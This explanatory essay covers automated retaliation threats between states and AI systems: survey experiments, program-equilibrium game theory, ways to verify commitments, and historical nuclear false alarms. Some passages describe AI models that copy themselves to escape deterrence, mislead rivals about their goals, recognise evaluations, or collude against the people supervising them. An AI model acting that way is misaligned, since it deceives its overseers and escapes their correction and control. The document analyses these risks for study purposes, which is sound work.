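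Schelling thought that governments could not create this sort of risk just by announcing it. In his view, a country would persuade nobody by saying that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and 7 per cent ready today. It had to do something that made the situation harder to control. Software with a random number generator could in principle set the odds exactly, which Cold War leaders could not do, but B would still need a reason to believe the stated odds.

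### Three experiments in Britain

Researchers have no historical cases of a state using an automated nuclear threat to coerce another, so Schwartz and Horowitz presented a hypothetical one to British respondents in three survey experiments. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still led by Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision to launch, while in the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if they detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

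The first experiment, in September 2023, involved 800 members of the public. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. Those who read about the automated threat gave estimates that were, on average, 12.3 percentage points higher than those of people who read the other version. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group. Between 42 and 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing it. This may be partly because Britain has a treaty obligation to defend Estonia and because respondents suspected that Russia was bluffing.

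The second experiment, with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024, was a harder test because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They did so since a real system might have an override. Respondents again found the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz's later article for War on the Rocks reports a gain of over 13 points in a sample of more than 1,000 citizens, probably this one. If so, the softer wording did not weaken the effect on belief. The effect on people's willingness to cross the line was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant.

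The third experiment, in October 2024, tested 117 Members of Parliament. Because the sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, equivalent to ten or eleven MPs. But the MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more credible. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier draft of the study, gives their average estimates of the chance of nuclear use as 38.5 per cent for the ordinary threat and 39.1 per cent for the automated one.

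Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons why MPs were more willing to yield to the automated threat even though they found it no more believable. The MPs may have been less confident in their estimate of its credibility, because the technology was unfamiliar and nobody can reason with a computer. They would then have yielded to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down to an unprecedented machine. If the second explanation is right, automation works partly by giving leaders an excuse to back down.

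The draft also suggests that automation mattered less to MPs than the 9-point figure implies. That figure comes from dividing a seven-point scale into those who supported crossing the line and those who did not. On the full scale, automating the threat lowered average support by only 0.18 points. MPs had first read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Replacing that warning with an explicit nuclear threat lowered average support by 0.39 points, about twice as much as automation did.

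Respondents' fear of accidents further complicates the results. In the first experiment, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken Russian launch by over 13 points, even if NATO never crossed the line. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could help Russia, since a frightened target may be more willing to back down. In the two-step game, however, NATO's choice should depend on how much crossing the line adds to the danger. Automation made crossing seem about 12 points more dangerous, roughly the same increase as for staying behind the line, so restraint seemed to offer no more safety under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Yet the share of people who strongly opposed crossing nearly doubled.

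This comparison is rough, because Schwartz and Horowitz did not design the two questions so that one answer could be subtracted from the other. But it suggests that many people were responding to a general sense of danger rather than making a calculation about retaliation. The first experiment in the draft also fits this reading, because belief that Russia would carry out its threat accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on support for crossing the line.

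### From British respondents to AI systems

The experiments are most relevant where people would decide whether to give in. If B belongs to a state or company, its owner might react much as the MPs did. Even then, the threat would usually be less frightening, because A's software would attack data centres rather than launch a nuclear strike on a European city. The experiments also stipulated that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system existed, and B's owner would have no such assurance.

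If B makes its own decisions, the MPs may be a poor guide to how it would react. *Explaining the Long Peace* examines an argument that deterrence worked in the Cold War "not because we are entirely rational" but "because we are human". If that is right, a rival that lacked human dread might be harder to deter than a government. An AI system that acted only on its best estimate of the risk would have treated 38.5 per cent and 39.1 per cent as nearly the same and had little reason to back down. But if B could inspect A's software and see that retaliation was certain, it might take the threat far more seriously than the British public took Putin's. The survey results don't show whether B would be easier or harder to deter than people are.

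They are also limited as a guide to A, the system making the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz's argument applies to computers that do not take costs into account. A simple launch system fits that description, but an AI system capable of running A's infrastructure would presumably weigh costs all the time, since this is part of what would make it useful. If such a system could decide after an attack whether to retaliate, it would compare −50 with −60 and do nothing, just as a human leader would. B therefore has no special reason to believe a threat because an AI system made it. The extra credibility comes from a fixed rule the system cannot reconsider.

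### Automation can protect an aggressor too

An aggressor can use the same mechanism. Suppose A takes over a payments network that B runs, then installs software that will attack B's data centres if B tries to take the network back. B faces the same choice as before, between holding back and suffering retaliation. In the scenario used in the British experiments, Russia had also invaded Estonia before it threatened anyone.

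Schelling distinguished deterrent threats, which are meant to stop an opponent from starting something, from "compellent" threats, which are meant to make an opponent do something or stop doing it. A deterrent threat can be passive. For example, a driver who parks across a road leaves the other driver to decide whether to crash. A compellent threat requires the threatener to make the dangerous move himself, or at least to set it in motion. An aggressor who seizes something quickly and then automates its defence can gain the parked driver's advantage, because the victim now has to make the next move. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that Putin's threat in their scenario could be either kind, depending on whether one thinks he is preventing a NATO attack or forcing NATO to abandon an existing promise.

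Automation may even help aggressors more than defenders. A threat to retaliate for a direct attack on one's own country is already fairly believable, as Kahn thought, so a machine has less to add. A threat to start a nuclear war to keep a neighbour's territory is much harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons are useful for anything beyond self-defence and concluded that nuclear blackmail fails because nobody believes it. Sceptics of nuclear coercion point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result, but India fought back. If nuclear blackmail fails because countries don't believe the threats, a device that makes those threats believable is dangerous even if it never malfunctions.

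The evidence so far suggests that automating a nuclear threat would shift opinion but not ensure that the threat succeeds. In their War on the Rocks article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest", and large numbers of respondents did not change their views. They also think the scenario was a hard test in some respects, because Britain has its own nuclear weapons and a duty to defend Estonia. They had expected an automated threat to provoke a stronger backlash, but it did not. In the first experiment, it did not significantly increase support for military spending compared with the ordinary nuclear threat, possibly because support was already high. An aggressor might therefore face little extra political backlash for automating a threat it was going to make anyway.

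### Could anyone deter an uncontrolled AI?

Some opponents will attack however credible the threat is. Schelling observed that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. He also worried about an enemy who could not control his allies or agents, or who had no tolerable alternative and would react "like a trapped lion". Making retaliation more certain does not deter any of these opponents, and in the game it reduces A's payoff by a further 10 each time one of them attacks. The possibility of facing such an opponent was one of Schelling's reasons for preferring to threaten a moderate risk when the enemy's motives were unclear.

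Generous and colleagues think that a powerful AI outside human control might be another such opponent. They argue that deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change its behaviour to avoid punishment, and that a highly capable, self-preserving AI is unlikely to share the incentives that make deterrence work. Economic sanctions, legal penalties and even physical force might lose their effect, they say, once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power. They first write that deterrence "might not make sense" against such a system, but later claim that the promise of retaliation cannot coerce it.

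That last claim is too strong. A system capable enough to threaten a state could presumably understand a threat, and it would have to weigh the drawbacks of its actions to plan effectively towards a goal. Generous and colleagues also assume that the system wants to preserve itself and has gathered computing power, so it has something to lose.

The point about copying is stronger. In the game, retaliation originally did 105 of damage to B. Suppose B is an uncontrolled AI with so many copies in so many places that retaliation would do only a tenth as much damage, or 10.5. The chance of retaliation needed to deter B then rises from about 4.8 per cent to about 48 per cent. If the damage falls below 5, B comes out ahead even when retaliation is certain, and automating the threat achieves nothing. Whether A can deter B therefore depends heavily on how many of B's essential resources A can find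 and reach. A system that can run only in a few large data centres would be much easier to threaten than one that can run on ordinary computers.

An uncontrolled system's goals also matter. A system that wants to go on doing something for a long time, such as running factories or accumulating resources, has reason to protect its future. One that wants to bring about a single event, and expects the attack to do so, may not care what happens afterwards. The system might also have good reason to mislead A about which kind of goal it has.

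Even if A can reach the system and understands what it wants, the threat may fail. The game assumes that B gets 0 if it holds back, but an uncontrolled AI might expect people to delete it as soon as they could. Holding back might then be worth −100 to it, the same as being punished. Like Schelling's trapped lion, it could be no worse off if it attacked, and even certain retaliation would give it no reason to wait. To deter it, people would have to offer it a tolerable future in return for restraint and persuade it that they meant it. Automatic retaliation would not help with that, and a government that regarded the system as a danger to everyone would find it hard to make such a promise sincerely.

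## Can an AI system bind itself, and can a rival check that it has?

A's threat worked in the two-step game because A's software could not reconsider the decision and B knew this. Real software is easy to change, and B can't see inside A's data centres. A therefore has to make its rule hard to undo and give B some way to check it.

B needs to know that A's software will retaliate if B attacks and won't strike otherwise. In the game, even a small chance of retaliation deters B, unless B also strongly fears an unprovoked strike. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the software will strike even if B holds back, holding back is worth −50 on average, and B attacks unless it puts the chance of retaliation above 55/105, or about 52 per cent. A rough check may be enough to make the threat work, but B needs a much better one to be confident that it will be safe if it doesn't attack.

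### Showing the other side the code

A could publish its code. Game theorists study this idea through program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing an action. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect, but each gains by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate. If one player submitted a different program, the other's program would defect, so neither has a reason to switch.

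*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) credits this program to the economist Preston McAfee, who published it in 1984. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) contains the same idea, and *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) developed it into a general theory. Tennenholtz started from the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. He defined a "program equilibrium" as a set of programs in which no player would gain by replacing their own.

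The same method works for retaliation. Suppose A submits this program:

```
if B attacks:
    attack B's data centres
else:
    do nothing
```

B submits a program that reads A's program and attacks unless A's would retaliate. B's program finds the retaliation rule and holds back, so both sides get 0. Neither side gains by switching programs. If A switched to one that never retaliates, B's program would attack and A would get −50. If B switched to one that always attacks, B would get −100.

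But B can use the same trick. If B submits a program that attacks regardless of what A's program contains, A's best reply is never to retaliate, because −50 is better than −60. Both sides may also submit stubborn programs at once. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants scheduling a meeting, each of which insists on its own principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. The meeting never happens, even though each program could read the other.

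Requiring identical programs would be dangerous between armed rivals, because B could provoke an attack by updating its software. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle", since a trivial difference in the text triggers the punishment. They study programs that run the opponent's program instead of comparing texts, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had earlier designed programs, in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, that look for a mathematical proof of what the other will do. These programs can also cooperate without being exact copies.

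A program that looks for proofs also needs a rule for when it finds none. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, compare two such rules. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the other program will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. But when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Their rules are the same except that cooperation and defection are swapped, so they must make opposite choices, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because it never cooperates with a program that defects.

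If defecting means attacking, DupocBot attacks a rival that would have left it alone, because it could not prove that the rival was safe. These are tiny programs in an artificial game, but they show that letting rivals read each other's code isn't enough to protect a peaceful one. Much depends on whether a system strikes or waits when it lacks proof.

AI models can already read short programs of this kind fairly well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. B would want to know much the same about A's software. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the names that described each strategy, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name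 in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness, so a threat to retaliate at random after one attack in twenty would probably be harder to check.

Newer models would probably score higher, but a real retaliation system would be much longer, and its developers might want to mislead the reader. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had AI agents write programs to play against each other and told some of the agents to use deception where it helped. Another AI model judged the code and found that misleading programs were rare except among those agents. They did not score much better than their opponents. The experiment also guaranteed that the code an agent showed was the code that ran.

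Program games generally make this assumption. In Tennenholtz's version, a shared computer runs both programs, and anyone who submits a faulty one suffers a heavy penalty. The shared computer makes the commitment hard to revoke. Without it, A could publish its retaliation program and later run a different one.

### Changing itself or its successor

A could instead retrain itself to want to retaliate. In the game, A does nothing after an attack because it prefers −50 to −60. If it valued punishing attackers enough, it would prefer to retaliate and would not want to undo the retraining. A could also build a successor with the same disposition and hand control to it.

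After an attack, A's owners would make the same comparison between −50 and −60, and they could still shut A down or retrain it. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can easily undo the training that developers often use to make models refuse requests. Training that makes a model retaliate would presumably be just as easy to undo. So even after examining A thoroughly, B would need to know that nobody had changed A since.

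A commitment is harder to make binding when it must also cover successor systems. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers a promise not to overrun other countries, which each AI system would pass on by refusing to help build a new one that lacks it. A promise to retaliate would face the same problems. Developers cannot yet reliably steer the behaviour of one system, let alone a long line of them. If they could make the promise last, they would give up the ability to correct a system's goals, which many researchers consider essential for preventing accidents. A mistake in the original rule would then pass to every later system.

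### Handing the weapon to a separate device

A could also put its attack software on an isolated machine that runs only the trigger rule and accepts no commands from A. The machine would then retaliate when triggered even if A had since decided against it. This would also be easier to check, because inspectors could read a short program, examine the machine and seal it without having to understand or even see A's models.

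Permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation, offer some precedent for locking weapons in this way. *Demonstrating Restraint* takes them as a sign that credible locks are feasible. But these links restrain individuals, not the military that owns the weapons. A's device would have to restrain its owner, who could break the seal, cut the power or unplug the network cable.

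The device would also need updates, because B may repair the flaw that the device's cyberweapon exploits. Anyone who can update the device can probably also change its rule or disable it, so A has to choose between a device that A cannot alter and one that will still work in two years.

The trigger rule would also have to be simple enough for inspectors to verify. They can fully understand a rule that only counts how many data centres have gone silent. If A adds an AI model to work out who was responsible, the inspectors have to predict how the model would judge an attack that has never happened. With current methods, A would struggle to make the trigger both easy to verify and good at judging evidence.

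### Leaving a deposit with a third party

A's last option is to give its cyberweapons to a third country that promises to use them if B attacks. A could no longer call off the retaliation, and the third country could confirm to B that it has the weapons. But B would wonder whether that country would attack for A's sake and risk retaliation itself.

A deposit might work better. Suppose A gives the third party something worth 15, which A forfeits if B attacks and A fails to respond. After an attack, doing nothing leaves A with −65, while retaliating leaves it with −60, so A prefers to retaliate. Any deposit worth more than 10 would be enough. The threat becomes credible without an automatic trigger, and A can investigate before acting. If the alarm is false, the third party returns the deposit.

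*Demonstrating Restraint* proposes a similar arrangement for the opposite purpose. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If it broke a promise not to attack others, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This solves the problem of when to return a deposit, since the United States could keep using the chips while the host holds them.

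B could verify a deposit more easily than a model's intentions, because the chips and the contract can be open to inspection. The difficulties are in enforcement. A could try to take the deposit back by force, and a deposit that seems large today might seem trivial to a country made rich by AI. The third party also has to decide whether B really attacked and whether A's response was adequate, and both sides would have reason to bribe or threaten it. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out transactions automatically, as a practical form of conditional commitment. A smart contract could hold the money, but someone would still have to supply the information about what had happened.

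### Proving that the code shown is the code running

All four methods require some evidence that the mechanism B inspects is the one that will operate. Duclaux and colleagues say that a player has "undetectable deviations" if it can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. They proved that if both players can do this, reading programs gains them nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game. The theorem covers games in which both sides choose at the same time, but the reasoning also applies to A's threat. If A can secretly replace its retaliation program, B must again guess what A would want to do after an attack.

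Cryptography lets B partly verify what its rival is running. A secure chip can produce a signed record of the program it has loaded, which B can compare with the published code. Hammond and colleagues also list cryptographic methods for proving how a developer trained a model or that a particular model produced a given output. These methods address the risk that a developer claims to run one kind of agent while running another.

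However, a signed record describes only one machine, so it can't rule out a hidden override elsewhere, such as a switch on the power supply or a filter that blocks the sensor readings. *Demonstrating Restraint* distinguishes between a rival verifying that the AI systems it knows about are safe and verifying that there are no others. The second might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country to rule out secret data centres. B would have the same difficulty confirming that A has no override and no second weapon that the published rule doesn't cover.

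A hidden override may not weaken the threat much. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A has an override and would use it. That leaves a 20 per cent chance of retaliation, well above the 4.8 per cent that deters B in the game. A hidden second weapon is a bigger problem for B, because it could strike B even if B does nothing.

Neural networks are harder to check than ordinary programs because nobody can reliably work out their behaviour from their weights. B could test a copy of A's model by showing it simulated attacks. But Duclaux and colleagues note that if B sees only how a program behaves on a set of tests, A can change how it behaves everywhere else without B noticing. Testing also works only if the system can't distinguish a test from a real attack, and some AI models can recognise when they are being evaluated. A catastrophic attack would be especially hard to simulate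 convincingly. Soviet officers could likewise tell an exercise from a real war, which made it harder to predict from exercises what they would do in a war.

Current technology falls well short of what B would need. *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) describes methods for verifying what an AI system can do and is inclined to do as "relatively nascent", and says they are especially hard to use when developers want to protect secrets. Mechanisms built into AI chips to enforce agreed limits might take several more years to develop. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the idea of agents reading each other's code had no practical applications yet. Two cooperating rivals could probably verify a short program on a sealed machine today, but they could not verify that an advanced AI model would retaliate after a real attack, or that its owner had no way to stop it.

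Even a feasible inspection would take time. Until it was finished, A's device could fire by mistake but would do little to deter B.

### Bluffs and secret triggers

If B can't check A's mechanism, A might as well pretend to have one. A successful bluff deters B as well as a real device would, takes fewer resources and can't go off by accident. In the game, B holds back even if it thinks that nine out of ten such announcements are bluffs, because a 10 per cent chance of retaliation is enough to deter it. The bluff is less likely to work if B has much more to gain from an attack.

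A could also build a real device, call it irrevocable and secretly keep an override. This gives A most of the deterrence and lets it stop retaliation triggered by a false alarm. Almost any sensible owner would want to do this, so B has good reason to doubt every claim that a device is irrevocable. To convince B, A would have to remove the override, which both of them might later need.

Spending a lot of money would not prove that the device is real, because A could build bunkers and servers whether or not the software inside would ever fire. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues similarly that a state planning aggression would pay as much as a peaceful one to look harmless, because it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive attack. A public test would be better evidence, as the Soviet test launch of 1984 might have been if anyone outside the Soviet Union had known what it was. But if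 A showed its cyberweapon working, B could learn how to block it.

A faces a similar dilemma over whether to disclose the trigger. If B knows that A's software responds to the loss of 30 per cent of its data centres within an hour, B can destroy 29 per cent, wait an hour and destroy more. A third party could use the same information to fake an attack. If A keeps the trigger secret, B can't tell which actions to avoid or whether a harmless action might set off retaliation.

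Negotiating the trigger would not remove the problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that each side would push for conditions that it secretly knew how to fool. A could show the full rule only to a neutral inspector, or publish the general rule and keep the exact threshold secret. Hammond and colleagues also recommend developing ways to monitor AI systems without exposing private information, including computation on encrypted data. Such methods might let B confirm that a rule ignores power cuts without learning how many destroyed data centres would trigger retaliation. Nobody has shown that this would work for a system that has to interpret an attack.

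### The power to commit also helps extortion

If researchers solved these problems, an AI system could prove that it would keep its word. Hammond and colleagues argue that this ability would be "dual-use" because it would make both promises and threats more believable. An AI agent could carry out agreements with conditions too complicated for an ordinary contract. But criminals who encrypt a victim's files could also collect more ransoms if they could guarantee to restore the files after payment, and states could use AI-controlled weapons to back long, detailed lists of demands.

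A can turn its retaliation program into a tool for extortion by changing only the condition, from "if B attacks" to "if B refuses to pay". B would rather give up something worth 90 than suffer damage of 100, and the better it can verify the program, the more certain it is to pay. Tennenholtz proved a general result that covers both deterrence and extortion. Programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others did their best to punish it. These outcomes include mutual cooperation, but also ones in which one side gets almost nothing beyond that minimum.

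Binding itself can also hurt an AI system. Hammond and colleagues point out that a rival may exploit an agent that has committed to cooperate whatever happens. Transparency carries a risk for people too. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma could sustain more cooperation when they knew more about each other. That might be reassuring between A and B, but the study was about AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work, and these could use the same knowledge to collude against the people supervising them.

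Hammond and colleagues want to keep people involved in high-stakes commitments and to limit where AI agents can make them. They also see promise in reputation systems, which may favour cooperation over coercion. An agent can become known for carrying out threats only if it carries some out, accepts the losses, and escapes punishment afterwards. But they recognise that a threat may be credible only to the extent that no person can intervene, which gives anyone who wants to be believed a reason to remove people from the decision.

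Their case study on automated deterrence uses Perimeter and the missile defence accident in Iraq to warn that inflexible commitments could bring short-term advantages but risk uncontrolled escalation. They describe Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable, but in other accounts officers made the final decision. The crew in Iraq could also have intervened, so neither case is a clear example of a machine that nobody could stop.

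## How often would an automatic trigger fire by mistake, and how often is too often?

Nobody has run an irrevocable retaliation system long enough to measure how often it fires by mistake. The closest evidence comes from nuclear warning systems, which detect attacks more or less automatically but leave the response to people. These systems have raised many false alarms, which people usually caught by checking something a simple rule would have ignored. The details of each case therefore help show which kinds of automatic trigger would have fired.

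### Five nuclear false alarms

On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a missile attack. According to Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the radar had been working for only a few days when it set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command responsible for missile warning. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. But the system did not predict where any missiles would land, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Engineers then stopped the computer from processing echoes from the moon. Soon afterwards, vehicles driving near the radar caused more false alarms, and once engineers had dealt with those, satellites caused more.

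On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, test data had accidentally entered the live warning computers. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion and says that software used to test the computers had somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him aboard. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers then checked the raw satellite data, contacted the radar stations and found no sign of an attack.

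A faulty component caused three more alarms in 1980. *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Jimmy Carter, dates them to 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. To check its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The component began changing some of the zeros to 2s at random. On 3 June the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles, then 200, and later 2,020. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. At one point the Pentagon's display showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly already landed.

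Officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not look like a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a Senate report (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). The precautions still continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a more senior conference to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. Under standard procedure, calling that conference also put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to fly, and the plane took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. NORAD then changed its software to catch the error, but the change did not work properly when the fault returned three days later.

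In one famous story, an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning and told him that the Soviet Union had launched 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when the aide called again to say it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's account places this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. A count of 2,200 would fit the faulty component.

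On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov decided not to report an alarm that showed five American Minuteman missiles about 20 minutes from Soviet territory. The usual explanation is that Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust. According to RTVI, Orlando thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if he had followed procedure. That is a guess, because they never had to decide, but an automatic trigger set to fire whenever a launch was detected would certainly have fired.

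In January 1995 Russian radar operators detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. By most accounts, it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and Norway's advance notice had not reached the operators. The alarm went as far as President Boris Yeltsin before the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia. Analysts disagree about how seriously Russian leaders took it.

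Neither country is known to have connected any of these warnings to an automatic response. The table shows what three possible rules would probably have done, judging from the fault in each case.

| False alarm | Fires on the warning system's alarm | Also requires direct confirmation from a second kind of sensor | Waits for nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960, moonrise | Fires | Could not be used, as no warning satellites were in service | Does not fire |
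| 1979, test data | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 1980, faulty component | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 1983, satellite error | Fires, unless it requires more than five missiles | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| 1995, scientific rocket | Probably fires | Might fire, because the rocket was real | Does not fire |

A rule that waits for explosions would have avoided all five mistakes. This supports Perimeter's design over the American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed. But waiting would protect System A less well against accidental triggering, because silent data centres are much weaker evidence of an attack than nuclear explosions.

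Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because "the human part correctly evaluated" the false information. That reassurance would not apply to an automatic trigger, which would remove the human part. The National Security Archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the alarms could have been more dangerous if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

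### How many warnings did people filter out?

These five cases are only the best known. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD and the other command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 about detections of possible threats to North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. That is about one every four days. Over the same 18 months, officers called four "threat assessment conferences", which brought in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. GAO counts five, because it includes the alarm of 6 June. The causes were the test data, the faulty component, a piece of an old rocket falling out of orbit, and a Soviet training exercise in which one of four missiles seemed to be on an unusual path.

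An automatic trigger tied to the first stage would have fired 78 times in 1979, and one tied to the second stage would have fired twice. None of the warnings reached the final stage, a "missile attack conference" with the president, but only because people decided which warnings to escalate. An automatic system would need another way to make that selection.

NORAD knew little about how often its equipment failed. Before June 1980, it kept no records of false messages from its computers and communication lines. Its spokesmen told Senate investigators that such messages might occur two or three times a year.

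### Why an accurate sensor can still be wrong most of the time

Even an accurate warning system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is 1 in 100,000, or roughly one attack every 270 years, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 days when there is no attack. Over a million days, the sensor would detect an average of 9.9 out of about ten attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. Only about 9 per cent of its roughly 110 alarms would be genuine.

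If p is the daily chance of an attack, d is the chance of detecting one and f is the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the general formula is:

chance that an alarm is genuine = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

A sensor that never missed an attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 9.0 to 9.1 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but even at a tenth of the original false-alarm rate, about half of all alarms would still be false.

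The example is also optimistic in assuming only one false alarm every 27 years. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that equipment faults alone caused two or three a year. At that rate, only about 1 alarm in 700 would be genuine.

If the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 100 per day in a crisis, about 99 per cent of the original sensor's alarms are genuine. Officers can consider the level of tension when they judge an alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that low tension between the superpowers made people sceptical of the 1979 warning from the beginning. A fixed rule responds to an alarm in the same way in calm periods and in crises unless its designers make it account for the difference.

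This is a good argument for switching on a trigger only during a crisis, as some accounts say the Soviet Union planned to do with Perimeter. But leaders have to judge the danger correctly. If they think the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 10,000, only half the alarms will be genuine. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, because both sides move forces and do other things that look threatening.

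### Two sensors and the faults they share

Requiring two sensors to agree is an obvious improvement. Hart and Goldwater call this a fundamental feature of the American system, which uses satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars to track the missile. This helps because sunlight reflected off clouds can set off a heat sensor without producing a radar echo.

Suppose A raises an alarm only when two sensors both report an attack, and the sensors are each as good as the one in the example and make their mistakes independently. Both would wrongly report an attack on only 1 day in 100 million, so an alarm would be genuine about 99.9 per cent of the time. The share of attacks missed would rise slightly, from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent, because there is now no alarm if either sensor misses the attack.

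Now suppose that something fools both sensors at once on 1 day in 100,000, which is the same as the chance of an attack. Over a million days there would be about ten false alarms and 9.8 genuine ones, so only about 49 per cent of alarms would be genuine. Adding a third sensor would not help if the same fault could fool it too.

The alarms of 1979 and 1980 both came from faults of this kind in the computers and communication equipment that handled the sensors' data. The satellites and radars themselves were working properly. In June 1980 NORAD could not see the false messages it was sending, because its own display received the data by a different route. Its staff told the other command posts that all was clear while its equipment was sending them warnings of incoming missiles. NORAD later added a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command also told its duty officers that, under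 most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

System A could easily make the same mistake. One bad software update or network failure could stop many of its hundreds of data centres from reporting at the same time. If A's rule counted each silent data centre as independent evidence of an attack, A would be far too confident that it was under attack. A would do better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as physical damage, network records and reports from people on site, and send them by separate routes.

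### Choosing between missed attacks and false alarms

The designers also have to decide how much evidence the trigger should require. Hart and Goldwater note that a warning system must be sensitive enough to catch every missile launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and call this "a continuing problem". If A makes its trigger less sensitive, the trigger will fire by mistake less often but will also miss more real attacks, so B will have less reason to fear retaliation.

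*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) models this choice for an alliance that jointly owns its weapons. Each member votes on whether to retaliate, and the alliance retaliates if enough members vote yes. For A, the voters could be separate sensors or AI models. Aambø calculates the chance of retaliation after a real attack, which determines how well the alliance deters, and the chance of retaliation after a false detection or an attack by someone else.

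In the most favourable of Aambø's cases, each of four members has an 85 per cent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 5 per cent chance of doing so when there was none. The model's formula gives these results:

| Votes required | Chance of retaliation after a real attack | Chance of accidental retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 99.9% | 18.5% |
| 2 of 4 | 98.8% | 1.4% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.0% | 0.05% |
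| 4 of 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% |

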